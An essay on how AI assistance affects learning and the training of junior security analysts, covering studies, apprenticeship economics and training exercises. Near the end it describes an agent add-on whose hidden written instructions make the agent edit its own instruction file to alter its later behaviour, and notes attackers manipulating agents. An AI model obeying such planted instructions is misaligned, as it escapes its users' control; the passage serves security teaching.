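Chess players learned with computers long before ChatGPT. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found in *Training with AI* that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. The gains were mostly among weaker players, and players at world-champion level did not improve, as Yao notes. Good human opponents were scarce, but a computer was always available, so players could practise more. They still had to find every move themselves and could not use the computer in tournaments.

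However, the computer did not make the mistakes that people make, so players who trained with it did not learn to exploit them. Practice teaches people about opponents like the ones they train with, which may matter for a security team whose only practice attacker is an AI model.

The call-centre study seems to contradict the idea that learners must do the work themselves. In *Generative AI at work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer service agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an assistant that used a version of GPT-3 to suggest replies during customer chats. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, the study covered 5,000 agents, and productivity rose by 34 per cent among novices and less skilled workers, with minimal effects for the most experienced.

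When the assistant broke down, agents still handled chats faster than before they had it. Outages are a useful test because the agents did not choose when they happened. Some agents would have become faster over those months anyway, but the assistant was introduced gradually, so the researchers could compare them with agents who did not have it yet. The outage result only covers speed, and faster replies aren't necessarily better.

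The agents probably learned because the assistant's suggestions contained what they needed to know. The suggestions drew on the conversations of the company's most productive agents, so novices who used the assistant repeatedly read how a good colleague would answer. Customers keep asking the same questions, so an agent who remembers an answer can reuse it.

AI advice doesn't always work this way. Yao cites research by Kanazawa and colleagues (2026) in which AI route suggestions made less skilled taxi drivers more productive without making them more skilled. A driver can follow a route without learning why it was a good one. Yao also cites Sundaresan and Güler (2025), who found that doctors' learning curves were flatter in emergency departments that had adopted a tool that recommends decisions.

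An AI verdict on a security alert may or may not help the analyst learn. The word "harmless" helps only with the current alert, as a route helps only with one trip. But if the assistant adds that students at this university often set up tunnels, the analyst can use that fact when the assistant is down, as the call-centre agents used the replies they remembered.

### Why the results differ

These results depend most on whether the AI replaces the learner's effort. Students' exam grades fell when the ordinary chatbot gave them solutions, but held up when the tutor left them to find the solutions themselves. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) draws on a trial with about 100 law students, some of whom used AI from the start of a task and others only for the final edit. The article concludes that AI can help with specific, well-defined tasks but may be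 counterproductive when it replaces careful reasoning.

The explanation is still unproven. Fan points out that researchers can randomly assign a chatbot but not the way a person thinks while using it. One student may click through hints without thinking, while another checks every line of a finished solution. None of the trials Fan reviewed randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves.

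Prior knowledge seems to help in some studies but not in others. The senior lawyers gained, but so did novice call-centre agents and weaker chess players. Shen and Tamkin's participants were professionals who already knew Python, yet they learned less with AI because they were new to the library. Prior knowledge may matter most when the learner has to judge the AI's output. A senior lawyer can see that a suggested claim is too narrow and learn by correcting it, while a junior may accept it. A novice call-centre agent could learn from a good reply even if they couldn't yet spot a bad one.

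Beginners can also get too little help. In a trial with 329 students that Fan cites, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared AI feedback that told students what to change with prompts that only asked them to reflect. Students who received directions had about three times the odds of revising their work, and those who received both were the most likely to revise. Novices given only the reflective prompts often did not know what to do with them. A tool that never gives answers could therefore teach a junior less than one that gives an answer after the junior has made a serious attempt.

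Good feedback may also explain why some uses of AI help people learn. In another trial that Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. Participants improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Chess players and call-centre agents also found out quickly how they had done, from the result of the game or the customer's next message. Patent lawyers, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a claim holds up, and SOC analysts seldom learn of the attacks they missed.

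Shen and Tamkin's quiz followed a single session, so participants had little time to find a better way of working with the assistant, and nobody knows whether those who did well still remembered the library a month later. Barcaui (2025) gave students a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had used a chatbot without restriction scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways, according to Fan. Studies lasting months or years are closer to real careers, but more people drop out and more other things change in the meantime.

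At work, juniors also have a reason to use AI in the way that teaches them less. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals. The experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while the novices more often delegated the task and copied the answer. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to get less of the task done. A junior with 30 alerts in the queue may know that investigating one before reading the AI's verdict would teach them more, but still read the verdict first.

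### The age of the models

Most of these results come from AI systems that are old by the standards of December 2026:

| Study | AI system | Year of the model's release | Time with AI before working without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Assistant using a version of GPT-3 | 2020 | Weeks to months |
| Bastani and colleagues | Two chatbots using GPT-4 | 2023 | Part of a lesson |
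| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant using GPT-4o | 2024 | One session |
| Autor and colleagues | InFlow, later with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | About 100 days |
| Yao | Unknown | Various | Up to three years |

Newer models could make the harm worse. GPT-4o could write the code for a short exercise, but the engineer still had to ask for it and put it in the right place. An agent can now complete a task that takes a skilled person a day, including running the tests and fixing its own errors, which leaves a learner less to do and decide. Agents also make fewer obvious mistakes, so people may stop checking their work, as the accountants did with their software.

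But the same models should be better teachers. Bastani and colleagues had to supply their tutor with the correct solutions, which a current model could work out for itself. It could also follow a learner's reasoning more closely and give a hint about the exact step that went wrong. None of the trials in the table tested such an agent or studied people learning security work.

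## Who pays to train a junior when AI does the junior's work

When a junior takes extra time over an alert to learn from it, the employer pays for that time. Training juniors has always cost employers money, since beginners are slow and senior staff have to correct them. Employers could usually afford it because the beginners also did necessary work.

### Cheap work in return for learning

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains how this bargain works. A novice has no money to pay a teacher and can't simply promise to pay later, so the novice does routine work for less than it is worth, and the employer keeps the difference in return for teaching. Luis Rayo, a professor of strategy at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, describes this work as the currency with which apprentices buy knowledge. If AI does the same work almost for free, the work loses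 its value as payment for training.

The bargain also eased a problem that the economist Gary Becker identified. An employer takes a risk by teaching skills that are useful at any firm, because a rival can hire the worker away after the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms protected themselves by having juniors bring in revenue while they learned. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, so it recovered its costs before the lawyer was ready to leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for the training first and hope that the lawyer stays.

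### A security firm's sums

An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a company that sells penetration tests. The company trains a junior for two years and expects to keep them for three more. During training, it pays the junior $60,000 a year, and a senior tester spends 300 hours a year teaching them, at $100 an hour. Before AI agents, the junior's scans, access checks and draft reports are worth $80,000 a year. Once agents do most of that work, the junior adds only $30,000 a year. After training, the tester brings in $20,000 a year more than they earn.

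| | Before AI agents | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's work, two years | $160,000 | $60,000 |
| Junior's pay, two years | −$120,000 | −$120,000 |
| Senior's teaching time, two years | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Gain from the trained tester, three years | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total for the company | $40,000 | −$60,000 |

A company loses money on training a junior when the junior's work is worth less than $60,000 a year. The company could make up the loss by halving the junior's pay to $30,000, but a graduate with other options would probably turn that down.

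AI may also make trained testers more valuable. If each one brought in $40,000 a year more than they were paid, instead of $20,000, the company would break even again. But if agents make every experienced tester more productive, rival companies will offer higher salaries, and the testers may receive most of the gain. The company that trained them profits only from the difference between what they bring in and what it has to pay to keep them.

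### Leavers and an uncertain future

The figures so far are for a company where every trained tester stays for three years. If one in three leaves as soon as the training ends, the company's expected gain from a trained tester falls from $60,000 to $40,000. It would still have made $20,000 on each junior before AI agents, but with them it would lose $80,000.

The company also can't be sure that it will need human testers in years three to five. Suppose it puts the chance at 60 per cent. Combined with the two-in-three chance that the tester stays, this gives a 40 per cent chance of any later gain, so the expected gain is $24,000. Under the old arrangement, training a junior would still make a small expected profit of $4,000. With AI agents, the expected loss is $96,000, because juniors no longer come close to covering their own costs.

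The calculation is different for society as a whole, because a tester who moves to a rival still protects somebody's systems. Suppose the junior could otherwise do a different job worth $60,000 a year, and that a trained tester working with agents does work worth $180,000 a year. Two years of training then cost society $120,000, which is the other job's output plus the senior's time, minus the value of the junior's own work. If the skill is still needed, society gains $360,000 over the following three years. Training is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the skill will still be needed is above one in three, and that threshold falls if the tester's career lasts longer. If the chance is 60 per cent, no company in this example would train a junior, although society would benefit if one did.

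Nobody knows the real chance, but the results that AI agents achieved in 2026 are a good reason to lower estimates of it. Firms may still overestimate how well they can manage without experts because, as Brookings points out, much of the present gain from AI comes from people who developed their judgement before they had AI.

### Who learns from whom

The example concerns how many juniors a company hires. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows how automation could do harm even if that number stayed the same. Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, builds a simplified economy on these assumptions:

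1. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices are all alike and have no money. Experts differ in skill.
2. An expert's output depends on their skill and on a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines do the tasks they can, better than novices would, and novices do the rest. Each expert who produces anything needs more than one novice.
3. Novices pick up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert, and in the next period they are exactly as skilled as that expert was.
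4. Novices compete for places with the best experts by accepting lower wages, but wages cannot fall below zero.

In the model, there are as many experts as novices, and each working expert takes several novices, so the least skilled experts get none and produce nothing. The next generation therefore learns only from the better experts and is more skilled on average. The economy grows because this happens in every generation.

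Some evidence suggests that it matters whom a beginner works with. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) of a large American company, in which young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to hire them away, as Becker would have expected. In another study, economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards.

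If machines learn to do more of the novices' tasks, each expert needs fewer novices, and the displaced novices go to weaker experts who previously had none. Everyone still has a job. Output rises at once because machines do the tasks better than novices did and more experts are producing. But some novices now learn from weaker experts and later pass on what they learned, so skill spreads more slowly from the best experts and growth falls.

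The market doesn't prevent this because of the limit on wages. Novices would gladly pay to work with the best experts, but they have no money, and a bank can't repossess tacit knowledge if they default on a loan. Top experts therefore replace novices with machines without fully accounting for what those novices would have learned and later taught.

### Three generations of gains

In Ide's formula, output eventually grows each period by a factor of *n*^θ, where *n* is the number of novices per working expert and θ reflects how common exceptional skill is. In one example, Ide sets θ at 0.5 and assumes that machines are twice as productive as novices and that automation reduces *n* from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth then falls from 30 per cent a period (√1.7 ≈ 1.30) to about 10 per cent (√1.2 ≈ 1.10). The group of experts who teach novices widens from the best 59 per cent to the best 83 per cent, so about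 29 in every 100 novices learn from an expert who would not have had a trainee before automation.

Output immediately rises to 2^0.5 × (1.2/1.7)^−0.5 ≈ 1.68 times what it would have been. Each period of slower growth then multiplies that ratio by (1.2/1.7)^0.5 ≈ 0.84:

| Periods after automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | −0.2% |
| 4 | −16% |

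Ide's choice of discount rate suggests that a period is about ten years, so the economy is better off for almost three decades. Whether automation is worthwhile overall depends on how much weight later generations get. Leaving out the cost of machines, automation lowers the total by about 17 per cent if future income counts for 4 per cent less with each year of delay, but raises it by about 7 per cent if the rate is 5 per cent.

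These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The model assumes that human experts will always be essential, which is bold over thirty years. It also produces lasting growth only if exceptional skill is fairly common. If such skill is rare enough, growth fades with or without automation, so there is no long-run growth for automation to slow.

Ide's experts also never lose their skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes a warning by Caosun and Aral that once experienced practitioners lose their skills, too few will remain to teach the next generation. If they are right, juniors could fail to develop skills because seniors have lost theirs.

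### When experts can take on more work

Ide's result could reverse if AI reduces the time an expert spends on each project, because the expert may then run more projects and take on more novices in total. In the illustration, an expert would have to run 42 per cent more projects to teach as many novices as before. Beane's star surgeons show that this can happen. They ran several operations at once, which gave their residents plenty of practice.

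The force is weak if the machines are only slightly better than novices, since the expert then saves little time. It is also weak if supervising the remaining novices takes up most of the expert's day. Ide thinks displacement has been stronger so far, since firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment, but admits that nobody has tracked whom the displaced juniors now learn from. Each remaining novice might also learn more, because an expert with fewer trainees can give each one more attention.

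### Checklists that teach nothing

In an extension of the model, some routine tasks are useful to the expert but teach the novice nothing, so growth depends only on the other tasks. Suppose each expert needs 1.7 novices, and 0.2 of that work teaches nothing. With Ide's other numbers, automating exactly those tasks permanently raises output by 22 per cent and leaves growth unchanged. If automation then takes over another 0.3 of the work, all of which novices learn from, growth falls from about 22 to 10 per cent a period.

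If machines only do the mechanical steps of a security checklist, such as sending the requests in an access check or copying addresses between browser tabs, juniors should lose little training, because they still make the judgements. However, Ide assumes that machines first take over the tasks with no learning value. AI assistants that supply a draft verdict along with the evidence take over the mechanical work and the judgement at the same time.

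Tasks that teach nothing can still pay for a junior's training, so automating them also creates a financial problem. The extension leaves this problem out because Ide doesn't work out its effect on wages. In the security company's calculation, the value of the junior's work fell by $50,000 a year. Even if AI took over only scans and copying, and the junior still learned everything useful, the company would lose money on the junior and might stop hiring. Checklists may therefore have mattered more for funding juniors' training than for what they taught.

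### When one apprenticeship stays profitable

That possibility is closer to the question in *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), which examines whether an employer can still profit from training one junior. In the paper's model, AI raises the skill a junior needs to be useful, because the junior must outperform AI. But it may also make a fully trained person more productive.

The result depends on a ratio called expertise leverage, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who can only just outperform AI. If this ratio is above *e*, the mathematical constant of about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, the employer has less knowledge left to sell and the training gets shorter. Further advances in AI may then end the training.

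A simplified version of such a model shows where *e* comes from. Suppose that a junior works without pay and can leave at any time to earn whatever their current skill is worth. To keep the junior, the employer must hold back enough teaching to make staying worthwhile. With *T* years left and an interest rate of *r*, the junior can have at most a fraction *e*^(−*rT*) of the final skill. The employer's profit from a training period of *T* years is proportional to *T* × *e*^(−*rT*), which is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. The junior then starts with 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, of the final skill. Nothing has to change if AI's skill is below that level, but if it is above, the employer must teach more at the start and has less left to teach in exchange for work.

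At an interest rate of 10 per cent, this training would last ten years. With a ratio of 2, it would last about seven years and the employer's profit would fall by only 6 per cent. With a ratio of 1.1, it would last less than a year and the profit would fall by 76 per cent. In this version, a ratio slightly below *e* does little harm, and the bargain breaks down only when AI is nearly as good as a trained person.

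If a trained tester produces $180,000 a year and a novice who barely outperforms AI produces $60,000, the ratio is 3. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $90,000 to be useful, the ratio falls to 2, and the tester would have to produce about $245,000 to raise it to *e* (about 2.72). But a ratio above *e* may not be enough for a real security company, which has to pay a normal salary from the first day and can't easily limit what juniors learn, because they can also practise at home.

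### Knowledge that everyone uses

Ide, like Garicano and Rayo, studies skills that pass from one person to another. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study knowledge that a whole community shares. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and a person who works to learn gains some of each. For example, an analyst who investigates a strange connection finds out whether the network is under attack and may also discover a new technique that other analysts can use.

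When AI advises people on particular cases, they make less effort to learn. They make better decisions today but add less to general knowledge. Because general knowledge makes effort more rewarding, its decline discourages effort further. If people readily cut back their effort and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice on each case remains good. Welfare is highest at some intermediate level of AI accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

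Acemoglu and colleagues see possible early signs in declining activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and on parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace. Both declines fit the model, but less activity on a website doesn't necessarily mean the world is losing knowledge. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model leaves out overlapping generations, meaning older people living alongside the young, and that including them would change its main results.

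The more serious doubt in late 2026 is whether general knowledge still depends so heavily on people, since AI models now find unknown software vulnerabilities themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their main conclusions still hold if AI generates some knowledge but can't fully replace human effort, although the collapse is then only partial. This mechanism becomes less of a concern as AI gets better at research.

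The paper's remedy would also work badly in security. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes it as a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Attackers would ignore both, and defenders with deliberately weakened tools would miss more attacks. Sharing incident reports more widely, which counts as better pooling, does not have this drawback.

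### Weavers and their looms

Machines have disrupted on-the-job learning before. Bessen (2008) studied cotton weaving in the nineteenth-century United States in *More Machines or Better Machines?*. Power looms took over most of a handloom weaver's work, but weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and notice faults before they ruined the cloth. A new weaver might keep a loom running only 20 per cent of the time, and took six months or more to become fully productive.

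In 1842 the mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, gave each weaver three looms instead of two. Even experienced weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 per cent. Output per loom took about a year and a half to recover. At the mill whose payroll records Bessen analysed, output per worker grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1835 and 1855, and unrecorded improvements to the machines could explain at most 0.3 percentage points of that. Bessen attributes much of the growth to what weavers learned on the job. *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, also by Bessen, concludes that mechanisation removed some of the weavers' skills but made the remaining ones more valuable.

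The mills also had a problem with workers leaving. According to Bessen's *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (2003), most weavers before 1842 were literate farm girls who worked there temporarily. They learned faster than the local residents who gradually replaced them, but the locals stayed longer, which made it worthwhile for the mills to invest more in training. Beginners also bore some of the cost. After a few weeks on a daily wage, they were paid by the piece, so slow learners earned less.

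The weavers are an encouraging example of Garicano and Rayo's rising ceiling. As machines did more of the work, each skilled weaver could run more of them, which made training more valuable. But *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2019) finds that since the 1950s automation has reduced demand for skilled craftsmen around the world, leaving fewer jobs in which people with little schooling could acquire valuable skills.

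The weavers' experience is a useful guide for security only if AI agents continue to need skilled people. An unattended loom stopped when its bobbin ran out, so a mill that trained nobody produced little cloth. AI agents can already finish many security tests unattended. If they still need expert supervision, senior testers may be in the position of weavers with three looms, and training others to join them could be profitable.

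### Subsidies, levies and repayment

A subsidy would have to cover the employer's expected loss. For the security company, that loss is $60,000 if trained testers always stay and are always needed, and $96,000 if there is only a 40 per cent chance of a later gain. The larger sum is 80 per cent of the junior's pay for two years. Silicon Continent reports a subsidy of this size in Singapore, where the SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement.

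Ensuring that the money buys training is harder. An employer could claim it for a junior who spends all day approving an agent's verdicts, or for one it would have hired anyway. The first kind of claim would be hard to detect without an agreed measure of a good investigation. Ide's model also implies that governments should subsidise places with good teachers rather than base subsidies only on the number of junior posts. Ide also mentions taxing or limiting tools that automate entry-level work, but in security this would burden defenders and not attackers.

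A training levy collects money from every employer in an industry and gives it to those that train. This addresses poaching, because a company that hires other firms' trainees has already paid part of the cost of training them. A loss of $96,000 over two years is $48,000 a year, so a levy of $1,000 a year per security employee would pay for one junior for every 48 employees. But a company that had replaced its whole security team with agents would pay nothing. A levy on total security spending, including software, would avoid that. Silicon Continent suggests that competitors could share training costs voluntarily, though a firm that stayed out could still recruit the people the others had trained.

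Under a repayment contract, the junior still pays for the training, but later. Kellogg Insight describes one version, in which trainees agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after training. If the tester accepted $20,000 a year less for three years, that would cover the $60,000 loss. Such a contract would address the central problem in Ide's model, that novices can't pay for teaching out of their future earnings.

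It would also put much of the uncertainty about AI on the person least able to bear it. If agents replaced human testers in the third year, the junior could owe money for a skill that nobody wanted. The contract could cancel the debt, but then the employer or lender would take on the risk and charge for it. The contract would also be hard to enforce. In Naked Capitalism's *Apprenticeship and the Rise of Europe*, economic historians describe the old contracts between masters and apprentices as incomplete in many ways. A court can establish that a junior left early much more easily than that an employer taught them to recognise an attack.

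Public subsidies spread the risk widely, and a government can change the number of posts each year as it learns what AI can do. Paying for 500 juniors at $96,000 each would cost $48 million. The government will have wasted most of that money if agents make the juniors' skills obsolete, but if experts turn out to be necessary and nobody has trained any, money alone won't produce them quickly.

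## Supplying the missing practice in security

Employers that can afford to train juniors still have to decide what the juniors should practise. If AI agents run the scans and sort the alerts, juniors have to learn through exercises, by working without AI for set periods, or by checking the agents' work. Security teams use all three methods, but researchers have rarely tested whether they make people better at spotting attacks.

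### Two staged incidents

Hahn and colleagues built a training exercise, the Mock-SOC, on a distinction they took from working analysts. They call knowledge of tools "perishable" because analysts lose it after changing jobs, and the ability to reason about an incident "non-perishable" because it lasts. Beginners usually have to learn both at once, and the researchers think that complicated tools hide the reasoning, so they removed the tools from the exercise.

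The researchers set up a small company network of 15 virtual machines and attacked it twice. In one attack, the intruder got in by phishing, forged the electronic tickets that prove a user's identity on a Windows network, and opened files the user had no right to see. The other used ransomware and began with a flaw in the company's web shop. They then cut each log down to at most five columns so trainees could read it without special software.

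The trainees were 25 students at one university, picked from more than 60 applicants because they already had some security courses, certificates or experience. They attended five sessions of three to four hours, and four trainees tried both incidents. After a short lecture, they received a description of the problem, a network diagram and a list of who had access to what. To see a log, they had to ask for that particular one and explain why they wanted it. One trainee, for example, requested the web server's log to look for injected code. At the end, they wrote a report, and the researchers took them through the solution.

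Seven of the 16 trainees in the sessions on the first incident understood the whole attack. Nobody would have completed the second incident by that standard, so the researchers dropped the measure and described how the trainees reasoned instead.

Trainees said that having to ask for data helped them learn. The lecture gave them somewhere to start, although some felt it made the attack obvious. They also picked up ideas by overhearing other trainees talk to the researchers, but lost much of this when a ticketing system replaced face-to-face requests for the second incident. Some obstacles had little to do with security. Several trainees assumed they couldn't search the web, as if the exercise were a closed-book exam, and one avoided using hints from the lecture because it felt like cheating. Few knew how to write up an investigation. The hardest part was putting the evidence in order, because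 trainees often found one piece and followed it without seeing how it fitted the rest.

Hahn and colleagues conclude that the trainees came to think more critically and confidently. But they had no comparison group and did not test anyone before the exercise or some months after it. An ordinary lab class might have taught just as much, and nobody knows whether the reasoning lasted, as "non-perishable" implies. To find out, researchers could randomly assign students to the Mock-SOC or to the same number of hours with a commercial tool. Three months later, both groups would investigate a new incident in software that neither had used.

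The trainees also knew from the start that an attack had happened. They practised working out how it happened, but an analyst doing triage mostly has to decide whether there was an attack.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people practise attack and defence. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a randomised trial, with 144 students from two universities, that compared two versions of a range exercise for junior SOC analysts. One was the version a commercial SOC already used, and the other was redesigned with more structured feedback and some competition. Students preferred the new version and finished it sooner, but learned the same amount. The shorter time would save an employer money, but the trial doesn't show that either version teaches more than no exercise.

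Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *EduSOC*, tested a simpler simulation that runs in a web browser. Students see a stream of invented alerts, look up the supporting records and decide which alerts are real attacks. They can question five AI characters, such as a network team and an identity team, who know only their own part of the evidence. Like the hint-giving mathematics tutor, these characters have instructions not to reveal the answer. Fifty students took a ten-question quiz before and after a 90-minute session, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale:

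| Students | Quiz score before | Quiz score after | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 management undergraduates | 7.18 | 7.27 | +0.62 |
| 20 IT and management undergraduates | 6.60 | 6.90 | +0.37 |
| 19 security postgraduates | 6.00 | 7.95 | +0.26 |

The students who learned least gained the most confidence. The groups were small, so this pattern could be chance, but it is a good reason not to judge training by how confident people feel afterwards. The postgraduates' gain is also uncertain, because everyone answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group. Higgins and colleagues suggest that people with more background knowledge may get more out of this kind of exercise. If so, complete beginners would need more teaching first.

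### Contests that an agent can win

There is better evidence that people learn from CTF contests, at least from before AI could solve the puzzles. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) cites research in which contests improved motivation and understanding compared with traditional lab classes. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of contests for schools, reports that pupils learned techniques normally taught at university, though some of its evidence is pupils' own opinion of their progress. Many people who enter contests learned outside work anyway. Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people about the Austrian contest and found that 93 per cent had taught themselves, while only 31 per cent had learned on the job.

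AI has changed what a contest requires of its players. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that agents reliably solve easy and intermediate puzzles in three of the main categories. When the researchers ran an agent on the puzzles from one beginners' contest, it solved 20 in under ten minutes, although the organisers had told them that language models were not much help. At another contest, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 puzzles. The other three included a game on a physical console and a challenge that required players to trick the organisers in person.

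One experienced player told Macaulay and colleagues that he had meant to learn cryptography but gave up because AI could do it all. Another had helped run a contest for younger players in which an AI explained concepts but would not solve the puzzles. Many teams tried to get answers from it, failed and lost interest in the puzzle. Another contest had a division for people working without AI, but few entered that division because it offered no reward. These accounts come from three interviews, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

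The puzzles still work as practice for someone who chooses to solve them by hand. An employer could also assign them as supervised exercises without AI, where nobody gains by skipping the work.

### A replay exercise

None of these exercises gives a junior SOC analyst much practice on the employer's own alerts. A replay exercise could provide that practice by using past alerts for which the SOC already knows the correct verdict. The trainee reads the evidence, commits to a verdict and immediately sees the correct one, with an explanation of which evidence was decisive.

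Take again the live queue in which ten of every thousand alerts are real attacks. If each alert takes 15 minutes by hand, a junior needs 250 hours to get through a thousand. The capable junior in that example passed on 48 alerts, including eight of the ten attacks, and heard nothing about the rest. In the replay, the evidence is ready, so each alert takes four minutes including the explanation. One alert in ten is an attack. A two-hour session every week for ten weeks gives these totals:

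| | Live queue | Replay exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's time | 250 hours | 20 hours |
| Alerts | 1,000 | 300 |
| Real attacks | 10 | 30 |
| Attacks with feedback | 8 | 30 |
| Harmless alerts with feedback | 40 | 270 |

The junior gets feedback on an attack every 40 minutes in the replay, compared with once every 31 hours in the queue. The difference would be larger if the real queue had fewer attacks. But thirty copies of the same attack would teach the junior little. According to *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, people learn to read X-rays from many carefully chosen examples and variations on them, and experts seem to notice departures from a mental picture of a normal image. The replay's designers therefore need to choose the harmless alerts as carefully as the attacks.

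Breast screening has a similar problem, since fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer. Trainees often practise on sets of cases with extra cancers, and a radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* complained that nobody usually teaches how to read normal cases.

Adding attacks to the replay can also make juniors overestimate how common attacks are. Suppose a clue is ten times as likely to appear in an attack as in a harmless alert. In the replay, where 10 per cent of alerts are attacks, an alert with that clue has about a 53 per cent chance of being an attack. In the live queue, where 1 per cent are attacks, the chance is about 9 per cent. A junior who expects attacks to be as common in the live queue as in the replay would escalate far too many alerts. Trainers could reduce the problem by explaining the difference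 and including some sessions with no attacks.

The answers may also be wrong. The capable junior closed 952 alerts, two of which were real attacks. If the 270 alerts labelled harmless came from a large archive with the same error rate, there would be a 43 per cent chance that at least one was an attack everybody had missed. The trainee would then learn to miss it too. Using alerts several months old would help, because some missed attacks come to light in that time, and a senior analyst could recheck the rest.

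Few SOCs have thirty varied attacks of their own to train with. The rest could stage more on a copy of their network, as Hahn and colleagues did, or borrow some from other organisations. But a borrowed attack may contain unfamiliar machine names or working hours, and trainees might learn to recognise those instead of the attack.

Even the employer's own archived alerts leave out some local knowledge. An archive from last year would show that students often set up tunnels, but not that a department changed its software last week. The trainee also can't phone the owner of a machine to ask what it was doing. Somebody has already collected the evidence, so the trainee never learns to notice when a search comes back empty because it covered the wrong log. The Mock-SOC's rule could teach part of that skill if trainees had to request each record.

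The share of correct verdicts would be misleading, as it is in a live queue, so the SOC should count the attacks caught and the false alarms separately. One trainee who catches 8 of the first 15 attacks and 12 of the last 15 may just have been lucky. Luck would be a poor explanation if ten trainees together went from 80 of 150 to 120 of 150, with the alerts in a different random order for each.

### Shifts without AI

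Juniors can gain current local knowledge by handling some live alerts without AI. A junior who did this one day in ten, at 20 alerts a day, would investigate about 440 a year. Only about four of those would be real attacks, so these shifts would complement a replay exercise well but couldn't replace it.

No one seems to have tested AI-free shifts in a SOC. The best support for them comes from airline pilots, who fly more steadily by hand if they have done it recently, but this is evidence about keeping a skill rather than acquiring one. Some evidence suggests that practice can work when employers build it into the working day. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes a randomised experiment in which ordinary employees received phishing exercises during their normal work for several weeks. They became better at detecting and avoiding phishing than a comparison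 group.

A cheaper option is to keep the AI on but hide its verdict until the junior has recorded their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who decided before seeing an AI's recommendation relied on it less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 122 questions that were difficult for an AI, seeing its two best answers helped people when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, its answers gave no meaningful help, and people often adopted its mistake. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern.

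People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can still switch to it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered first and then saw the AI's answer. When the two differed, participants switched 82 per cent of the time if they had been least confident in their own answer, and 36 per cent of the time if they had been most confident. A novice who switches when unsure may be acting sensibly, but an overconfident novice will keep a wrong verdict.

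These experiments measured how much people relied on AI, not how much they learned. Recording both verdicts could also save teaching time. If a junior disagrees with the AI on 3 of 20 alerts, a senior analyst could review just those three. But nobody would review an attack that both the junior and the AI had missed.

### Auditing AI from the first day

Some people think juniors should skip manual triage altogether. In *Efficiency Today, Vulnerability Tomorrow*, Cicero, the marketing chief of a security firm, proposes that they become "AI engineers" who instruct, audit and tune the agents, and that employers pair them with senior specialists. Cicero argues, without testing the claim, that this work builds deep technical judgement. The opposing view is that reviewers need judgement before they start, and Happe and colleagues warn that an unskilled operator may be unable to step in when an attacker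 manipulates an agent.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Security students in two university classes had to decide whether to install three add-ons for an AI agent. One add-on saved reminders about assignments. Its code was harmless, but it included written instructions for the agent to add the reminders to the agent's own instruction file, where they could change its later behaviour. Students who found nothing wrong with the code tended to conclude that the add-on was safe. They knew how to review code but had not learned what else to look for.

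The students gave a recommendation, ran a security scanner and then revised their recommendation. Some used the scanner's finding to question their first view, while others just copied it. Afterwards, six of the 11 who answered the surveys described more specifically what to check. All 11 felt able to decide whether an add-on was safe to install after the class, but six had already felt able to before it, when they probably were not. Wen and colleagues did not collect the recommendations, so they can't tell whether the students' decisions improved.

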